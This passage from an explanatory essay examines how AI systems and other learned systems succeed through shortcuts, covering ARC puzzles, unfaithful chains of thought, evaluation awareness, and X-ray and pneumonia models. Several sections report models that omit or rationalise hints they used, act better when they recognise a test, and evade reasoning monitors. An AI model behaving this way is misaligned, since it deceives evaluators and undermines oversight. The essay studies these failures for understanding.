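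All of this assumes that the models used the rules they stated. Beger and colleagues found that the grid matched the stated rule in over 90% of cases, but a match is weaker evidence than it seems, because a rule can fit the answer even if the model didn't use it. Claude 3.5 Haiku's explanation that it carried the 1, for example, also leads to the right answer for 36 + 59. The models' statements of unintended rules are more believable, because a model that had picked the middle colour would have little reason to describe sorting numbers by how often they appear. If models sometimes used a shortcut and then described the obvious rule, the true share of shortcuts could be higher than 27%.

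The researchers acknowledge other limits. They allowed one attempt per puzzle, didn't use the models' highest effort settings, and had to grade the rules by judgement, though pairs of graders agreed on 85% of a sample. When they ran 48 puzzles three times each, a model's rule got the same grade all three times in only just over half of the cases. People might also have used number patterns if they had seen digits.

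A preliminary experiment tested the role of the digits more directly by replacing each one with a symbol such as "?" or "&", which leaves the logic of every puzzle unchanged. Averaged over two runs, the score of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 fell from 79% to 65% on the original ARC and from 23% to 15% on its harder successor, ARC-AGI-2. Number-based shortcuts could explain the drop, but so could the model's greater exposure to digits in training. Most of its successes on the original puzzles evidently didn't depend on the digits.

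Scores have since risen sharply. Chollet and colleagues reported in *ARC-AGI-2* that o3 scored 3% on that test in May 2025. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8% in November 2026, according to ARC Prize figures that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. On the newer ARC-AGI-3, the model scored 100% with a setup adapted for OpenAI's models and 70.3% with the standard one. The rates of unintended rules in o3 and its contemporaries are therefore a poor guide to current models. But the new scores count only successes, so they don't show whether shortcuts have become rarer.

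### What an exam assumes about the person taking it

Schools also infer competence from performance. An exam covers a small part of a subject, yet a student who does well usually understands much of the rest. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, argue that exams work because people misunderstand concepts in only a few predictable ways. Someone who thinks the lines of a haiku have 5, 8 and 5 syllables, instead of 5, 7 and 5, will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so a few questions can reveal the mistake.

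They define an interpretation of a concept as a function *f* that assigns 1 to whatever it counts as valid and 0 to everything else. Let *f*\* be the correct interpretation, and let *F*ₕ be the set of interpretations that people might hold. A keystone is a smallest possible set of questions *S* for which the following is true:

if *f* is in *F*ₕ and *f*(*x*) = *f*\*(*x*) for every *x* in *S*, then *f* = *f*\*

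A language model's interpretation may not be in *F*ₕ, in which case the model can answer every keystone question correctly and still have the wrong interpretation. Mancoridis and colleagues call this "potemkin understanding," after the sham villages of Russian legend.

Suppose, for example, that people hold only three views of what a haiku is: a 5-7-5 poem, a 5-8-5 poem, or any poem with three lines. One question about a 5-8-5 poem on tax returns is a keystone, because only people with the correct view will reject it. But a program that accepted any three-line poem about nature would also reject it, and would pass the exam without counting syllables. Concluding that the program understands haiku would be the same kind of mistake that Clever Hans's admirers made when they assumed that a horse could get sums right only in the way a person does.

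To look for potemkins, the researchers tested whether models could use concepts they had defined correctly. Seven models defined 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, and got 94% of the definitions right. With the concepts they had defined correctly, they made mistakes in about 28% of judgements about whether something was an example, and in about 40% of the tasks that involved writing or editing examples. (The paper gives the error rate for judgements as 0.55, because it doubles the rate so that guessing scores 1.) In one case, GPT-4o explained an ABAB rhyme scheme correctly, completed a poem with a word that didn't rhyme, and then correctly judged that it didn't rhyme.

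*Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that students also memorise definitions they can't apply, and that the study has no human baseline. The missing baseline is a serious gap because the argument depends on a contrast with people. Mancoridis and colleagues reply in part with examples of mistakes they think no person who understood the concept would make. They also simulated stricter keystones that required several correct judgements as well as a definition, and found that passing these predicted how models did on further questions only slightly better.

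Their other measurements don't need a human baseline. When they asked models to judge examples the models had written themselves, the judgment contradicted the original intention in about 11% of cases, ranging from under 2% for o3-mini to 32% for GPT-4o. They also had models write new questions related to ones they had answered correctly, answer them, and grade the answers. The grades conflicted with the models' own answers about 31% of the time. Mancoridis and colleagues regard this as a lower bound on misunderstanding, because either the answer or the grade must be mistaken. But the method doesn't distinguish misunderstandings from slips, such as the linkage-inspector misreading the rods one time in ten.

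A single question can also reveal a shortcut. One question in *BrainBench* (Tang, 2026) is whether to walk or drive to return a rental car to an agency across the street. The rule "it is near, so walk" works for most errands but fails here because the car has to go too. Tang wrote 100 such questions in 20 categories. Claude Opus 4.6 answered 80% correctly when allowed to reason at length, compared with 40% for the much older GPT-4o. Across eight models, accuracy was 40% on questions like the one about the car.

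Tang argues that the models know the car must be present but fail to use that knowledge. The rapid improvement between generations fits the view that such failures aren't permanent, and newer models have since replaced all eight that were tested. The test has no formal human baseline. The paper also describes ten attempts per question but reports only 300 responses per model, which works out to three per question.

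### The dispute over "The Illusion of Thinking"

Before answering, many recent models write a chain of thought, which is text that reads like the reasoning that led to the answer. Developers train these "reasoning models" to write it because it improves their answers. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple (2025) tested such models with puzzles they could make harder without changing the rules.

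One of the puzzles Shojaee and colleagues gave the models was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the solver moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without ever placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With *n* disks, the shortest solution has 2ⁿ − 1 moves. The models did well with a few disks, but their accuracy fell to nearly zero with more. As the number of disks approached the point where they failed, the models also wrote shorter chains of thought, though they were well below their length limit. Putting the solution method in the prompt didn't help. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models had not developed problem-solving abilities that generalise.

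Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a reply that Claude Opus largely wrote, blamed the design of the tests. In another of the puzzles, River Crossing, pairs of people cross a river by boat under certain restrictions. No solution exists for six or more pairs with a boat for three, yet the researchers marked the models wrong for failing to find one. Lawsen also argued that the models could work out how to solve the Tower of Hanoi but cut their answers short rather than write out hundreds of moves. When asked instead for a short program to print the solution for 15 disks, several models nearly always succeeded, though Lawsen acknowledged running too few trials for reliable statistics.

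A small rate of slips could also produce an apparent collapse. If a model gets each move right 99.5% of the time, its chance of finishing without a mistake falls quickly:

| Disks | Moves | Chance of no mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 86% |
| 8 | 255 | 28% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.6% |

Slips would also explain why giving the models the method didn't help, because the hard part is carrying it out. But they don't explain why the models wrote less on harder puzzles. Length limits don't explain it either, because a nine-disk answer needs only about 5,000 tokens (the short pieces of text that models read and write) and the limit was 64,000. Lawsen acknowledges this and suggests that the models misjudged how much they could write.

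The program for 15 disks isn't decisive either, because the Tower of Hanoi is a standard exercise in programming textbooks and a model could reproduce the program from memory. A variant with an unfamiliar rule would better test whether the model could work out a method.

The reply largely leaves the most troubling result for the models unanswered. Claude 3.7 Sonnet could make about 100 correct moves in the Tower of Hanoi but failed River Crossing with only three pairs, which can be solved in 11 moves. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that the model had seen fewer examples of such puzzles because they are rarer on the web. If so, it relied more on familiar solutions than on a general method, but they had no access to the training data and could not check.

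Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI told Quanta Magazine that the Apple results were "wrong" and came from a training quirk in models that are now obsolete. He said models from GPT-5.5 onwards don't have the problem. This is plausible given how much models have improved, but he gave no test results and said it would be interesting to revisit the experiments.

### Explanations that leave out the hint

If a chain of thought accurately described how a model reached its answer, an evaluator could read it to see whether the model had taken a shortcut. In 2025 Anthropic tested whether chains of thought are accurate in this way by adding hints to multiple-choice questions. Some prompts included a remark that a Stanford professor favoured a certain answer, and others hid the answer in what looked like data about the question. The researchers compared the answers with and without each hint to tell when a hint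 had changed the answer, then checked whether the chain of thought mentioned the hint.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints it used 25% of the time, and DeepSeek's R1 did so 39% of the time. When the prompt described the answer as coming from unauthorised access to a system, Claude mentioned the hint 41% of the time and R1 19%. The chains of thought that omitted the hint were longer on average, so the models weren't leaving it out to be brief. Training Claude to make better use of its chain of thought made it mention hints more often at first, but the rate levelled off at 28% on one set of questions and 20% on another.

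The researchers then trained models on questions with hints towards wrong answers, and rewarded them for choosing those answers. The models learned to choose the hinted answer in over 99% of cases, but in most versions of the experiment they mentioned the hint less than 2% of the time. Instead, they often wrote an argument for the wrong answer. This is hard for an evaluator to detect because the chain of thought looks like an honest mistake about the subject.

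Barez and colleagues describe a case in which researchers also traced the model's internal activity. The prompt contained a trigonometry problem and a hint that the answer was 4. The model wrote a derivation in which a cosine came to 0.8, and arrived at 4. The tracing showed that the model had worked backwards from 4 and chosen 0.8 because it would produce that answer.

Anthropic acknowledges that the questions in the hint experiments were artificial and easy enough that the models may not have needed a chain of thought. On a harder task, a model might need to write down its reasoning to get the answer. Barez and colleagues cite a warning by Zaman and Srivastava that such tests can overstate the problem. An explanation can leave something out without being false, just as a student who recognised an answer from a past paper might still give a correct argument for it.

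Later researchers have looked for misleading explanations without planting hints. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found rare cases with naturally worded prompts, and concludes that a chain of thought is better for flagging unreliable answers than for certifying good ones. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) describes an automated method that changes details of a prompt to find what affects a model's decision. It found many cases in which the chain of thought left out something important. *Lie to Me* (2026) cites an experiment in which reasoning models were substantially more truthful about hints than ordinary models, though that experiment used only one kind of hint.

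An explanation can also be wrong when the answer is right. In one example from Barez and colleagues, a model calculates the longest side of a triangle as 16, then uses the correct value of 13 in the next step without mentioning the change. A careful reader can catch this error without access to the model, but would need to see the prompt to find the hint in the trigonometry problem.

These failures matter because many researchers rely on the explanations. Barez and colleagues used GPT-4o to classify 1,000 recent papers that used chains of thought. They estimate that about 22% relied on them to explain how a model worked. Among 35 papers on medical AI, the figure was 40%. Outsiders will find it hard to run the hint tests on the newest models, because OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic no longer publish their reasoning models' raw chains of thought.

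### Steps that do little work

A chain of thought might mention every important influence and still contain steps that the model doesn't use. In *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured how much each step affects the answer. They slightly changed the numbers in a step, had the model answer immediately, and recorded how its confidence in its original final answer changed. They did this both with the earlier steps intact and with the numbers in those steps changed too.

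Let *y*\* be the model's original answer. X is 1 if the step is intact and 0 if altered, and C is 1 if the earlier steps are intact and 0 if altered. For each value of C, the effect of the step is

E(C) = P(*y*\* | C, do(X = 1)) − P(*y*\* | C, do(X = 0))

and the step's score is the average size of the two effects, ½(|E(1)| + |E(0)|). For instance, suppose that altering a step lowers the model's confidence from 0.98 to 0.97 when the earlier steps are intact, and from 0.40 to 0.10 when they aren't. The score is ½(0.01 + 0.30) = 0.155. The first effect alone would suggest that the step hardly matters, but the second shows that the model can use it when the same information isn't available elsewhere.

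Zhao and colleagues call a step "decorative" if its score is 0.005 or less. In a revised version of the paper that covers recent models, they found that on a standard set of maths problems, nearly 60% of steps were decorative in Qwen3.6-35B, about 35% in Kimi-K2.6 and nearly 30% in Nemotron3-Super-120B. Even steps in which a model appears to check its work could be decorative. In one example, they altered earlier numbers but left a correct check in place, and the model did not use the check and gave the wrong answer.

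Removing the lowest-scoring half of the steps from a finished chain of thought left most of the accuracy intact, but the model may still have needed those steps to produce the chain. A step may help a model find the next one and become unnecessary once the next one is written down. Because the researchers made the model answer immediately after each step, their score also doesn't measure any effect the step has on later steps.

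A further experiment partly answers this objection. Zhao and colleagues trained a smaller model on shortened chains of thought, and its average output on the maths problems fell from 732 tokens to 488 while its accuracy stayed at 88%. So the model could omit about a third of its text even when it had to find the solution itself.

Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, tested whether people can tell which steps in a model's chain of thought affect later ones. They took chains of thought for simple maths problems, removed one earlier sentence at a time, and regenerated a later sentence to see whether its meaning changed. They then showed 80 people with university degrees the later sentence and four earlier ones, and asked them to choose the one whose removal had changed it. Participants were right 29% of the time, against 25% for guessing.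 Even on questions where at least half of them agreed, the most popular choice was right only about 40% of the time.

In one problem, a man runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week. The later sentence was "Each sprint is 60 meters." Removing an earlier sentence that gave the same distance made no difference, presumably because the distance was also in the question. But without the sentence "Hmm, let me break this down step by step," the model began to plan instead of stating the distance.

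The example suggests a milder reading of the result. Removing that sentence changed what the model wrote next, but not necessarily its final answer. People may have looked for the sentence that supplied the information, which is reasonable when reading an argument but doesn't predict well what a language model will write. Either way, someone who reads a chain of thought as an argument can be wrong about what caused each part of it.

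Quanta Magazine describes experiments from Subbarao Kambhampati's laboratory at Arizona State University in which replacing correct reasoning with incorrect or irrelevant text didn't make a model worse at a formal reasoning task. Researchers at New York University found that strings of dots could sometimes replace a chain of thought. These results show that extra text can help a model for reasons unrelated to the text's meaning. They don't show that the largest models use it this way, and Zhao and colleagues found that removing high-scoring steps quickly made answers worse.

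### Answers settled too early

A model that takes a shortcut may settle on its answer before it has written much reasoning. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When Confidence Rises Too Early*, use this to detect shortcuts without relying on what the chain of thought says. After each step, they make the model begin an answer and measure how concentrated its probabilities are, using their entropy:

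H = −Σ *p*ᵢ log₂ *p*ᵢ

If four answers are equally likely, the entropy H is 2 bits. If one has a probability of 0.97 and the others 0.01 each, H is about 0.24 bits. Low entropy near the start of the chain of thought means that the model has committed to an answer early. Zhang and colleagues plot this commitment against progress through the chain and use the area under the curve as a warning score.

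To create known shortcuts, researchers gave some models a hint from a supposed Stanford professor. They trained others on questions whose index number was the correct answer, or with a faulty marking program that accepted any multiple of five. They counted a response as using a shortcut if it passed with the hint or faulty marking but failed without it.

On responses from Qwen2.5-3B, a small model, the method gave a shortcut response a higher warning score than an honest one in roughly 78% to 90% of random pairs on maths problems and 64% to 77% on code. On a combined measure of missed shortcuts and false alarms, where 1 is perfect, the method scored 0.73 to 0.91 on maths. GPT-4o, which judged the same responses by reading the chain of thought, scored 0.60 to 0.64.

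The method is promising because an evaluator doesn't need to guess the cue or know the right answer. But a model can also settle on an answer early because the question is easy or because it has memorised a similar one. Zhang and colleagues used only hard maths questions, which makes early confidence more suspicious than it would be in ordinary use. They tested models with 3 and 4 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading ones. The method also requires access to the model's probabilities.

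### Does it matter how a model gets its answers?

Kambhampati thinks reasoning models work by "approximate retrieval", which is between pattern matching and reasoning but closer to pattern matching. On this view, the chain of thought is like mumbling to jog your memory, in that it adds text that makes a useful continuation more likely, whether or not the text describes a real process. Kambhampati told Quanta Magazine that models improve at maths and code because people can check the results automatically and train on the successes. If so, newer models handle longer problems because they have absorbed more examples, probably without learning the underlying method in most cases.

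This hypothesis fits the irrelevant reasoning text and the failures on River Crossing. New solutions to open problems are harder to explain this way, because no model could simply retrieve them. Kambhampati accepts those achievements, and could answer that a model can combine familiar steps in a new order. But that also describes many human proofs, so such results can't count for or against the hypothesis until its proponents specify what retrieval can't do.

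Melanie Mitchell, a member of the ConceptARC team, accepts that a chain of thought improves answers but thinks the reasons behind them matter for trust. Mitchell compares language models to AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins. Nobody knows exactly what statistical patterns AlphaFold uses, but scientists can still use its predictions. How much the reasons matter depends on the use. If nobody can check each answer, people must rely on the model to stay right in new cases, which they have less reason to expect if it uses a shortcut.

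Bubeck considers it "more productive to talk about what [language models] can do" than to argue about how they do it. OpenAI wants to build models that solve important problems and speed up science, and a correct solution is valuable for that purpose however the model found it. Bubeck also says that the models reason as a human would, but correct solutions alone can't establish that claim about how they work.

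Bubeck's argument is strongest when someone can check the answer. Mitchell's is strongest when nobody can, as may happen when a medical adviser with a perfect record on past cases is asked about a patient unlike any of them and the doctor has no independent way to check the advice in time.

### Proofs that need no trust in their author

Mathematics comes closest to being a field in which only the answer matters. A proof checker such as Lean is a program that tests proofs written in a precise formal language. It accepts a step only if the step is an axiom, a previously proved result, or something that follows from earlier steps by a fixed rule. The rules never lead from true statements to a false one, so if every step passes, the last line must be true if the axioms are. An accepted proof is equally valid whether it came from a mathematician, a language model or a program that typed at random,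 because the checker doesn't use any information about who wrote it.

A proof that the checker accepts is therefore correct even if a shortcut helped someone find it. If a model guessed a key step because it resembled one in a textbook, the checker would still reject the proof unless the step followed logically. People only need to confirm that the formal statement expresses the theorem they intended.

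Whatever produced a long, valid proof must have had a good way of choosing steps. If a proof takes 100 steps with ten possible choices at each, there are 10¹⁰⁰ sequences to try, too many for anyone to find a valid one by luck. If nobody had proved the theorem before, the whole proof can't have been copied either.

But an accepted proof doesn't show what that way of choosing was, or whether the author could explain the idea, notice where else it applies, or adapt it if one assumption changed. A proof gives the reasons a theorem is true, which needn't be the reasons a model wrote each line. The model's chain of thought could be full of decorative steps and the proof would still be valid.

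When a model works with a checker, it may also be unclear which of them accounts for a success. Quanta Magazine notes that Google DeepMind's AlphaProof Nexus relies on Lean, a proof checker. Suppose that a model produces a correct proof in one attempt out of a thousand, and a checker discards the failures. After 5,000 independent attempts, the two together have a 99.3% chance of success, even though the model alone is nearly always wrong. According to Bubeck, the OpenAI model that solved the unit distance problem in May 2026 worked without Lean, so a checker filtering its attempts can't explain that success.

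### Passing a safety test by recognising it

Evaluators use safety tests to predict how a model will behave after the test is over. An evaluator might put a model in a simulated office and see whether it misuses a password. If it doesn't, the evaluator hopes it will behave as well in a real office. That hope is less justified if the model behaved well because it recognised the test.

Suppose a model takes improper actions in 1% of tasks when it thinks it is being tested and in 10% when it doesn't. It recognises 80% of tests and never mistakes real work for a test. Evaluators will see improper actions in 0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 10% = 2.8% of tests, while the rate in use is 10%. If the next version recognises 95% of tests and is otherwise the same, the measured rate falls to about 1.5%. The developer would report that improper actions had almost halved, although the rate in use would still be 10%.

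Recent results could reflect such an effect. OpenAI reported in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026) that its new models took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks than GPT-6 Astra. Mowshowitz reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card* that the system card, the report on testing that accompanies a model's release, also found more signs that GPT-6.2 Astra knew when it was being evaluated. This awareness may not explain the improvement, since the model may behave better whether or not it recognises a test.

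If recognising a test does affect a model's behaviour, it could do so in more than one way. Training might have taught the model a shortcut, to be careful whenever a task looks tidy and artificial like a test, without any representation of what tests are for. The model might then also be careful in a real office that happened to look artificial. Alternatively, a model might correctly represent that evaluators are watching and behave well to pass. This knowing exploit would be more worrying, because the model could stop behaving well once it had worked out that the test was over.

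To find out whether recognizing a test affects a model's behavior, evaluators need to vary that recognition while keeping the task the same. They could make a test more realistic, or tell the model that a real-looking task is a test, and compare how it behaves. Pfungst's blinders likewise changed what the horse could see without changing the sum. This is harder with a language model, because a capable model may notice giveaways that evaluators have missed.

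Reading a model's chain of thought is of limited help in telling whether it has recognised a test. A remark such as "this looks like a test" is good evidence that it has, but the lack of such a remark is only weak evidence that it hasn't. In the hint experiments, for example, Claude 3.7 Sonnet did not mention three quarters of the hints that had changed its answers. The GPT-6.2 system card also reports that in some tests the new model was better than before at evading monitors that read its reasoning.

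## Case reports from engineering, medicine and science

Researchers designed most of the tests described so far to find out how a system succeeds. Engineers and doctors usually care only whether it succeeds, so they may learn what it relies on only by accident, or when someone moves it to a new place. Their reports matter because they describe misleading cues that nobody planted.

### Circuits that relied on their surroundings

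In the 1990s Adrian Thompson of the University of Sussex had a computer design a circuit by trial and error on a real chip. The circuit, described in *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* (Thompson, 1997), had to tell a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone using 100 cells that the computer could connect in any pattern. Many people thought this was impossible because the chip had no clock to time the tones, and each cell reacts within a few nanoseconds, while the tones' cycles are about a hundred thousand times longer.

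The computer started with 50 random designs, scored each one on the chip, and bred the next 50 from the better ones, adding small random changes. The best of the original designs gave the same output for both tones. After about 4,100 generations, the best design switched cleanly between the tones, giving 5 volts for one and 0 for the other.

To find out which cells mattered, Thompson held their outputs constant and kept each change that did not impair the circuit's performance. The circuit needed only 32 cells. Some of these had no connection through which they could affect the output, yet holding one of them constant badly disrupted the circuit. Thompson suggested that they acted on their neighbours through the power supply or by electromagnetic coupling. Later measurements made the circuit harder to explain, because it showed no activity during each high half of the incoming wave but still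 responded to how long that half had lasted.

The design worked across the ten-degree temperature range in which it had evolved, but its output flickered when Thompson warmed the chip with a light bulb or opened the laboratory windows on a cool evening. Moving the design to another part of the same chip reduced its score by about 7%, but another 100 generations of evolution corrected the loss. Without these checks, a manufacturer might have copied the design onto thousands of chips and found many of them unreliable.

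The chip's quirks, unlike the lamp above the lever, did cause the success. The circuit was fragile because those quirks were specific to one piece of silicon at certain temperatures. Thompson proposed evolving future designs on about ten chips at once, held at different temperatures, so that only designs that worked on all of them would score well.

*The Evolved Radio and its Implications* (Bird and Layzell, 2002) describes a similar experiment, which tried to evolve an oscillator, a circuit that generates a regular signal, from ten transistors. Ten of the 20 runs produced oscillators within 1% of the target frequency. Some other circuits also scored well, but an oscilloscope showed only a weak signal whose frequency kept changing. They were amplifying radio signals from nearby computers instead of generating their own, with the tracks of the circuit board acting as an aerial. They scored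 well because the scoring rule rewarded a strong output, even if it was noise, and used only a two-millisecond sample of the signal.

The evolved radio circuit would have had no signal to amplify away from the computers. Other circuits in the same line of research relied on nearby equipment in different ways. One type worked only while the oscilloscope was plugged in, and some oscillators stopped when somebody disconnected a soldering iron on a nearby bench. Bird and Layzell were pleased with the radio because a sensor had evolved without anyone specifying one, but it would have been less useful to an engineer who needed an oscillator.

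### The tanks and the weather

The best-known story of this kind is about the US Army. Researchers train a neural network to find tanks hidden among trees, and it classifies every photograph correctly, including ones not used in training. It then fails on a new set of pictures. Somebody notices that the photographer took the tank pictures on cloudy days and the pictures without tanks on sunny days, so the network had learned to recognise the weather.

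The neural net tank incident probably never happened. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* collects versions of the story published since the early 1990s, and they differ on nearly every detail. In some, the tanks appear on the sunny days. In others, the clue is the angle of the shadows or a difference in how someone developed the film. People discover the mistake within hours, during a demonstration to the military, or after delivery to the Pentagon, depending on the version. No version can be traced to a report by anyone who took part.

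The tank story may have grown out of a question from the audience at a talk. *Machine learning and unintended consequences*, a LessWrong post, quotes an email from the computer scientist Edward Fredkin about a talk in Los Angeles some fifty years earlier. The speaker described a neural network that detected tanks, and Fredkin stood up and said that it had only learned to tell bright pictures from dim ones. Nobody seems to have shown that Fredkin was right. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* suggests that the talk was about a project from the early 1960s whose photo processing removed differences in overall brightness. One of the project's researchers recalled that it worked well enough for the Army to classify the final reports.

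The story is useless as evidence because nobody can check what the network relied on or how anyone found out, although the missing source doesn't prove that no such network existed. Even a real experiment can become a misleading anecdote. In another popular example, a network told wolves from dogs by the snow in the background, but the researchers had trained it badly on purpose to see whether people would notice what was wrong with it.

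### X-rays that reveal the hospital

The evidence from medicine is better because researchers have published the data and tested the explanations. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained neural networks to find signs of pneumonia in chest X-rays. The images came from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, the National Institutes of Health (NIH) near Washington, and a group of hospitals in Indiana.

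The measure of accuracy here is the AUC, the chance that a network gives a higher score to a randomly chosen image with pneumonia than to a randomly chosen image without it. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1. A network trained on images from Mount Sinai and the NIH reached 0.931 on new images from the same two places, but only 0.815 on images from Indiana.

The difference arose largely because pneumonia was much more common at Mount Sinai, where 34% of images showed signs of it, than at the NIH, where about 1% did. In the combined set, about 91% of the images with pneumonia came from Mount Sinai, and about 80% of those without it came from the NIH. A rule could therefore do well by ranking every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image, without using any information about the patient's lungs. Zech and colleagues found that this rule had an AUC of 0.861.

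The network could easily have used such a rule. A similar network that the researchers trained to name the hospital correctly identified more than 99.9% of images from Mount Sinai and the NIH. One clue was the metal token that technicians place in the corner of an image to mark the patient's left or right side. Removing the tokens would not have hidden the hospital, because on average nearly three quarters of the regions of an NIH image were each enough to identify its source.

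The AUC at each hospital separately also suggests that the network used this information. It was 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at the NIH, both far below the combined figure of 0.931. The combined figure can be higher than both only because it includes comparisons between patients at different hospitals. These make up about three quarters of the total, and the network must have ranked roughly 98% of them correctly.

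To test the explanation, Zech and colleagues built five training sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. They kept the overall rate of pneumonia at 5% but varied how the cases were divided between the hospitals.

| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate at the NIH | AUC on new images from both | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.90 | 0.64 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.86 | 0.65 |
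| 5% | 5% | 0.74 | 0.73 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.81 | 0.70 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.85 | 0.68 |

The more strongly the hospital predicted the diagnosis, the better the network did on images from the same hospitals. When the hospitals had equal pneumonia rates, the networks no longer did better on those images than on images from Indiana. This is strong evidence that the networks used the difference between hospitals. It is weaker evidence that using it made them worse in Indiana, because only 39 of the Indiana images showed pneumonia and the estimates there are imprecise. The original network, trained on the natural mixture, did better in Indiana than networks trained on either hospital alone. Its main fault was that its test score greatly overstated how well it worked.

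A hospital that relied on that score would have got worse results than it expected. When set to catch 95% of pneumonia cases, the network wrongly flagged 29% of the images without pneumonia in the combined test. In Indiana it would have wrongly flagged 77% of such images, and it did just as badly on the NIH images alone, even though the NIH had supplied much of its training data.

### COVID-19 and the letter in the corner

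Two years later, many researchers trained networks to detect COVID-19 on even worse data. They took positive images from one collection and negative images from another, so any difference between the collections matched the diagnosis perfectly. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee rebuilt networks of this type in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (2020). One of their datasets combined 408 images of COVID-19 patients, from scientific publications and websites, with more than 112,000 older images from the NIH. The other used images from a single region of Spain, which they expected to have fewer such differences.

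DeGrave and colleagues found that networks trained on either dataset had an AUC above 0.99 on new images from the same sources, but only 0.76 and 0.70 on images from the other dataset. They had lost about half of their advantage over guessing. Simpler networks lost as much. The drop remained when the researchers counted a Spanish image as positive only if a radiologist had seen signs of the disease, so different definitions of COVID-19 in the two datasets are unlikely to explain it.

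To find the cues, the researchers mapped which parts of an image influenced the network. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they frequently highlighted the letters that mark left and right, and they also highlighted the image's edges. To test whether the letters affected the diagnosis, the researchers swapped them between a positive and a negative image. In the example they show, the network's estimated probability that the healthy patient had COVID-19 rose from about one in a million to about 50%. Swapping random patches of the same size usually had much less effect. Moving a patient's shoulders to the top corners of the image, where they tended to be in the collection of positive images, also raised the estimate, but only to about 1%.

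The networks did detect some real signs of the disease. DeGrave and colleagues trained another program to alter healthy images until they resembled positive ones, and it clouded the lungs, as the disease does, but also changed letters and borders. They concluded that only a minority of the networks' performance came from genuine signs of COVID-19. The evidence makes this plausible, but they did not measure how much of the networks' remaining performance at new hospitals came from cues that both datasets shared.

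Testing a network at another hospital, the usual remedy, can fail to reveal that it relies on such shared cues. The networks could recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam equally well in both datasets. If either is correlated with COVID-19 everywhere, a network can rely on it and still pass the test. Zech and colleagues describe a similar danger with collapsed lungs, which doctors treat by inserting a chest tube. A network that learns to detect the tube may do well at every hospital but miss patients in an emergency department who have not yet had one inserted.

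According to the University of Washington, DeGrave thought it unlikely that hospitals had used the COVID-19 networks widely, though at least one, COVID-Net, had reached several hospitals. A doctor who relied on such a network could have sent an infected patient back to a shared ward because the network had based its prediction on a letter in the corner of the X-ray.

### When a correct prediction is a bad guide to action

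In the cases so far, the shortcut eventually produced wrong answers. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a shortcut that could have killed people even though its predictions were right. In the mid-1990s, researchers in a large American project tried to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit them and treat the others at home. A program that learned simple rules from past cases found, surprisingly, that patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die.

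Pneumonia patients with asthma did die less often than other pneumonia patients. Doctors knew that pneumonia is especially dangerous for people with asthma, so they usually sent them straight to intensive care, where the treatment worked well. Using the prediction that they were at low risk to decide who could go home would have denied them the treatment that kept their death rate low.

Some invented figures show how this works. Suppose that 10% of all pneumonia patients die, but only 5% of those with asthma, because all of them get intensive care. If they were treated at home, 20% would die. The difference is between seeing and doing:

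- P(death | asthma) = 0.05
- P(death | asthma, do(treatment = home)) = 0.20

A model that predicts a 5% risk of death for patients with asthma is correct about the patients in the records. But if a hospital sends home everyone whose predicted risk is below 8%, it will send home the patients with asthma, and four times as many of them will die.

More testing on past patients would not have revealed the problem, because the doctors had given the test patients the same care. Another hospital's records probably would not have helped, because its doctors would also have treated asthma as a danger sign. The researchers found the problem because the rule was short enough to read and a person with medical knowledge could see it was absurd.

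The project's most accurate models were neural networks, which nobody could read in this way. On one set of patients, they had an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a standard method that gives each fact about a patient a fixed weight. The researchers assumed that the networks had also learned the asthma rule, but did not show this directly. They knew several ways to correct that fault, but worried that the networks might have learned others like it. For example, the networks might have learned that pregnancy lowers the risk, because pregnant women also get prompt care. The researchers chose logistic regression for use with patients. It had learned the asthma rule too, but they could change the weight by hand.

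Readable models need not be much less accurate. Caruana and colleagues later trained a newer kind of readable model on 9,847 of the patients and tested it on another 4,352. It was slightly more accurate than the other methods they compared on the same patients. Graphs show how each fact about a patient affects the model's predicted risk, and a few more show the effects of pairs of facts. The model again contained the asthma rule, and it also predicted lower risk for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, which the researchers suspected was another effect of early treatment. Someone still has to recognise each such rule as suspicious, and a harmful rule that sounds sensible could escape notice.

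Whether the original model needs correcting depends on its use. Caruana (2022), in *Friends Dont Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, calls it a good model for health insurers. An insurer who wants to know how many patients will die under the usual care has no reason to remove the effect of that care. A doctor deciding whether to provide that care needs the second of the two probabilities above. If every patient with asthma received the same treatment, the records alone may not be enough to estimate it.

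### Medical questions without the picture

Researchers still worry about wrong cues in medical images. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* (Zhang, Griner and colleagues, 2023) reports that these cues can be found even when they are as subtle as an X-ray's contrast and sharpness, which depend on the equipment. *A Bio-Inspired Framework for Reducing Appearance Bias Dominance and Framing Sensitivity* (2026) lists high accuracy based on the wrong cues as a major concern.

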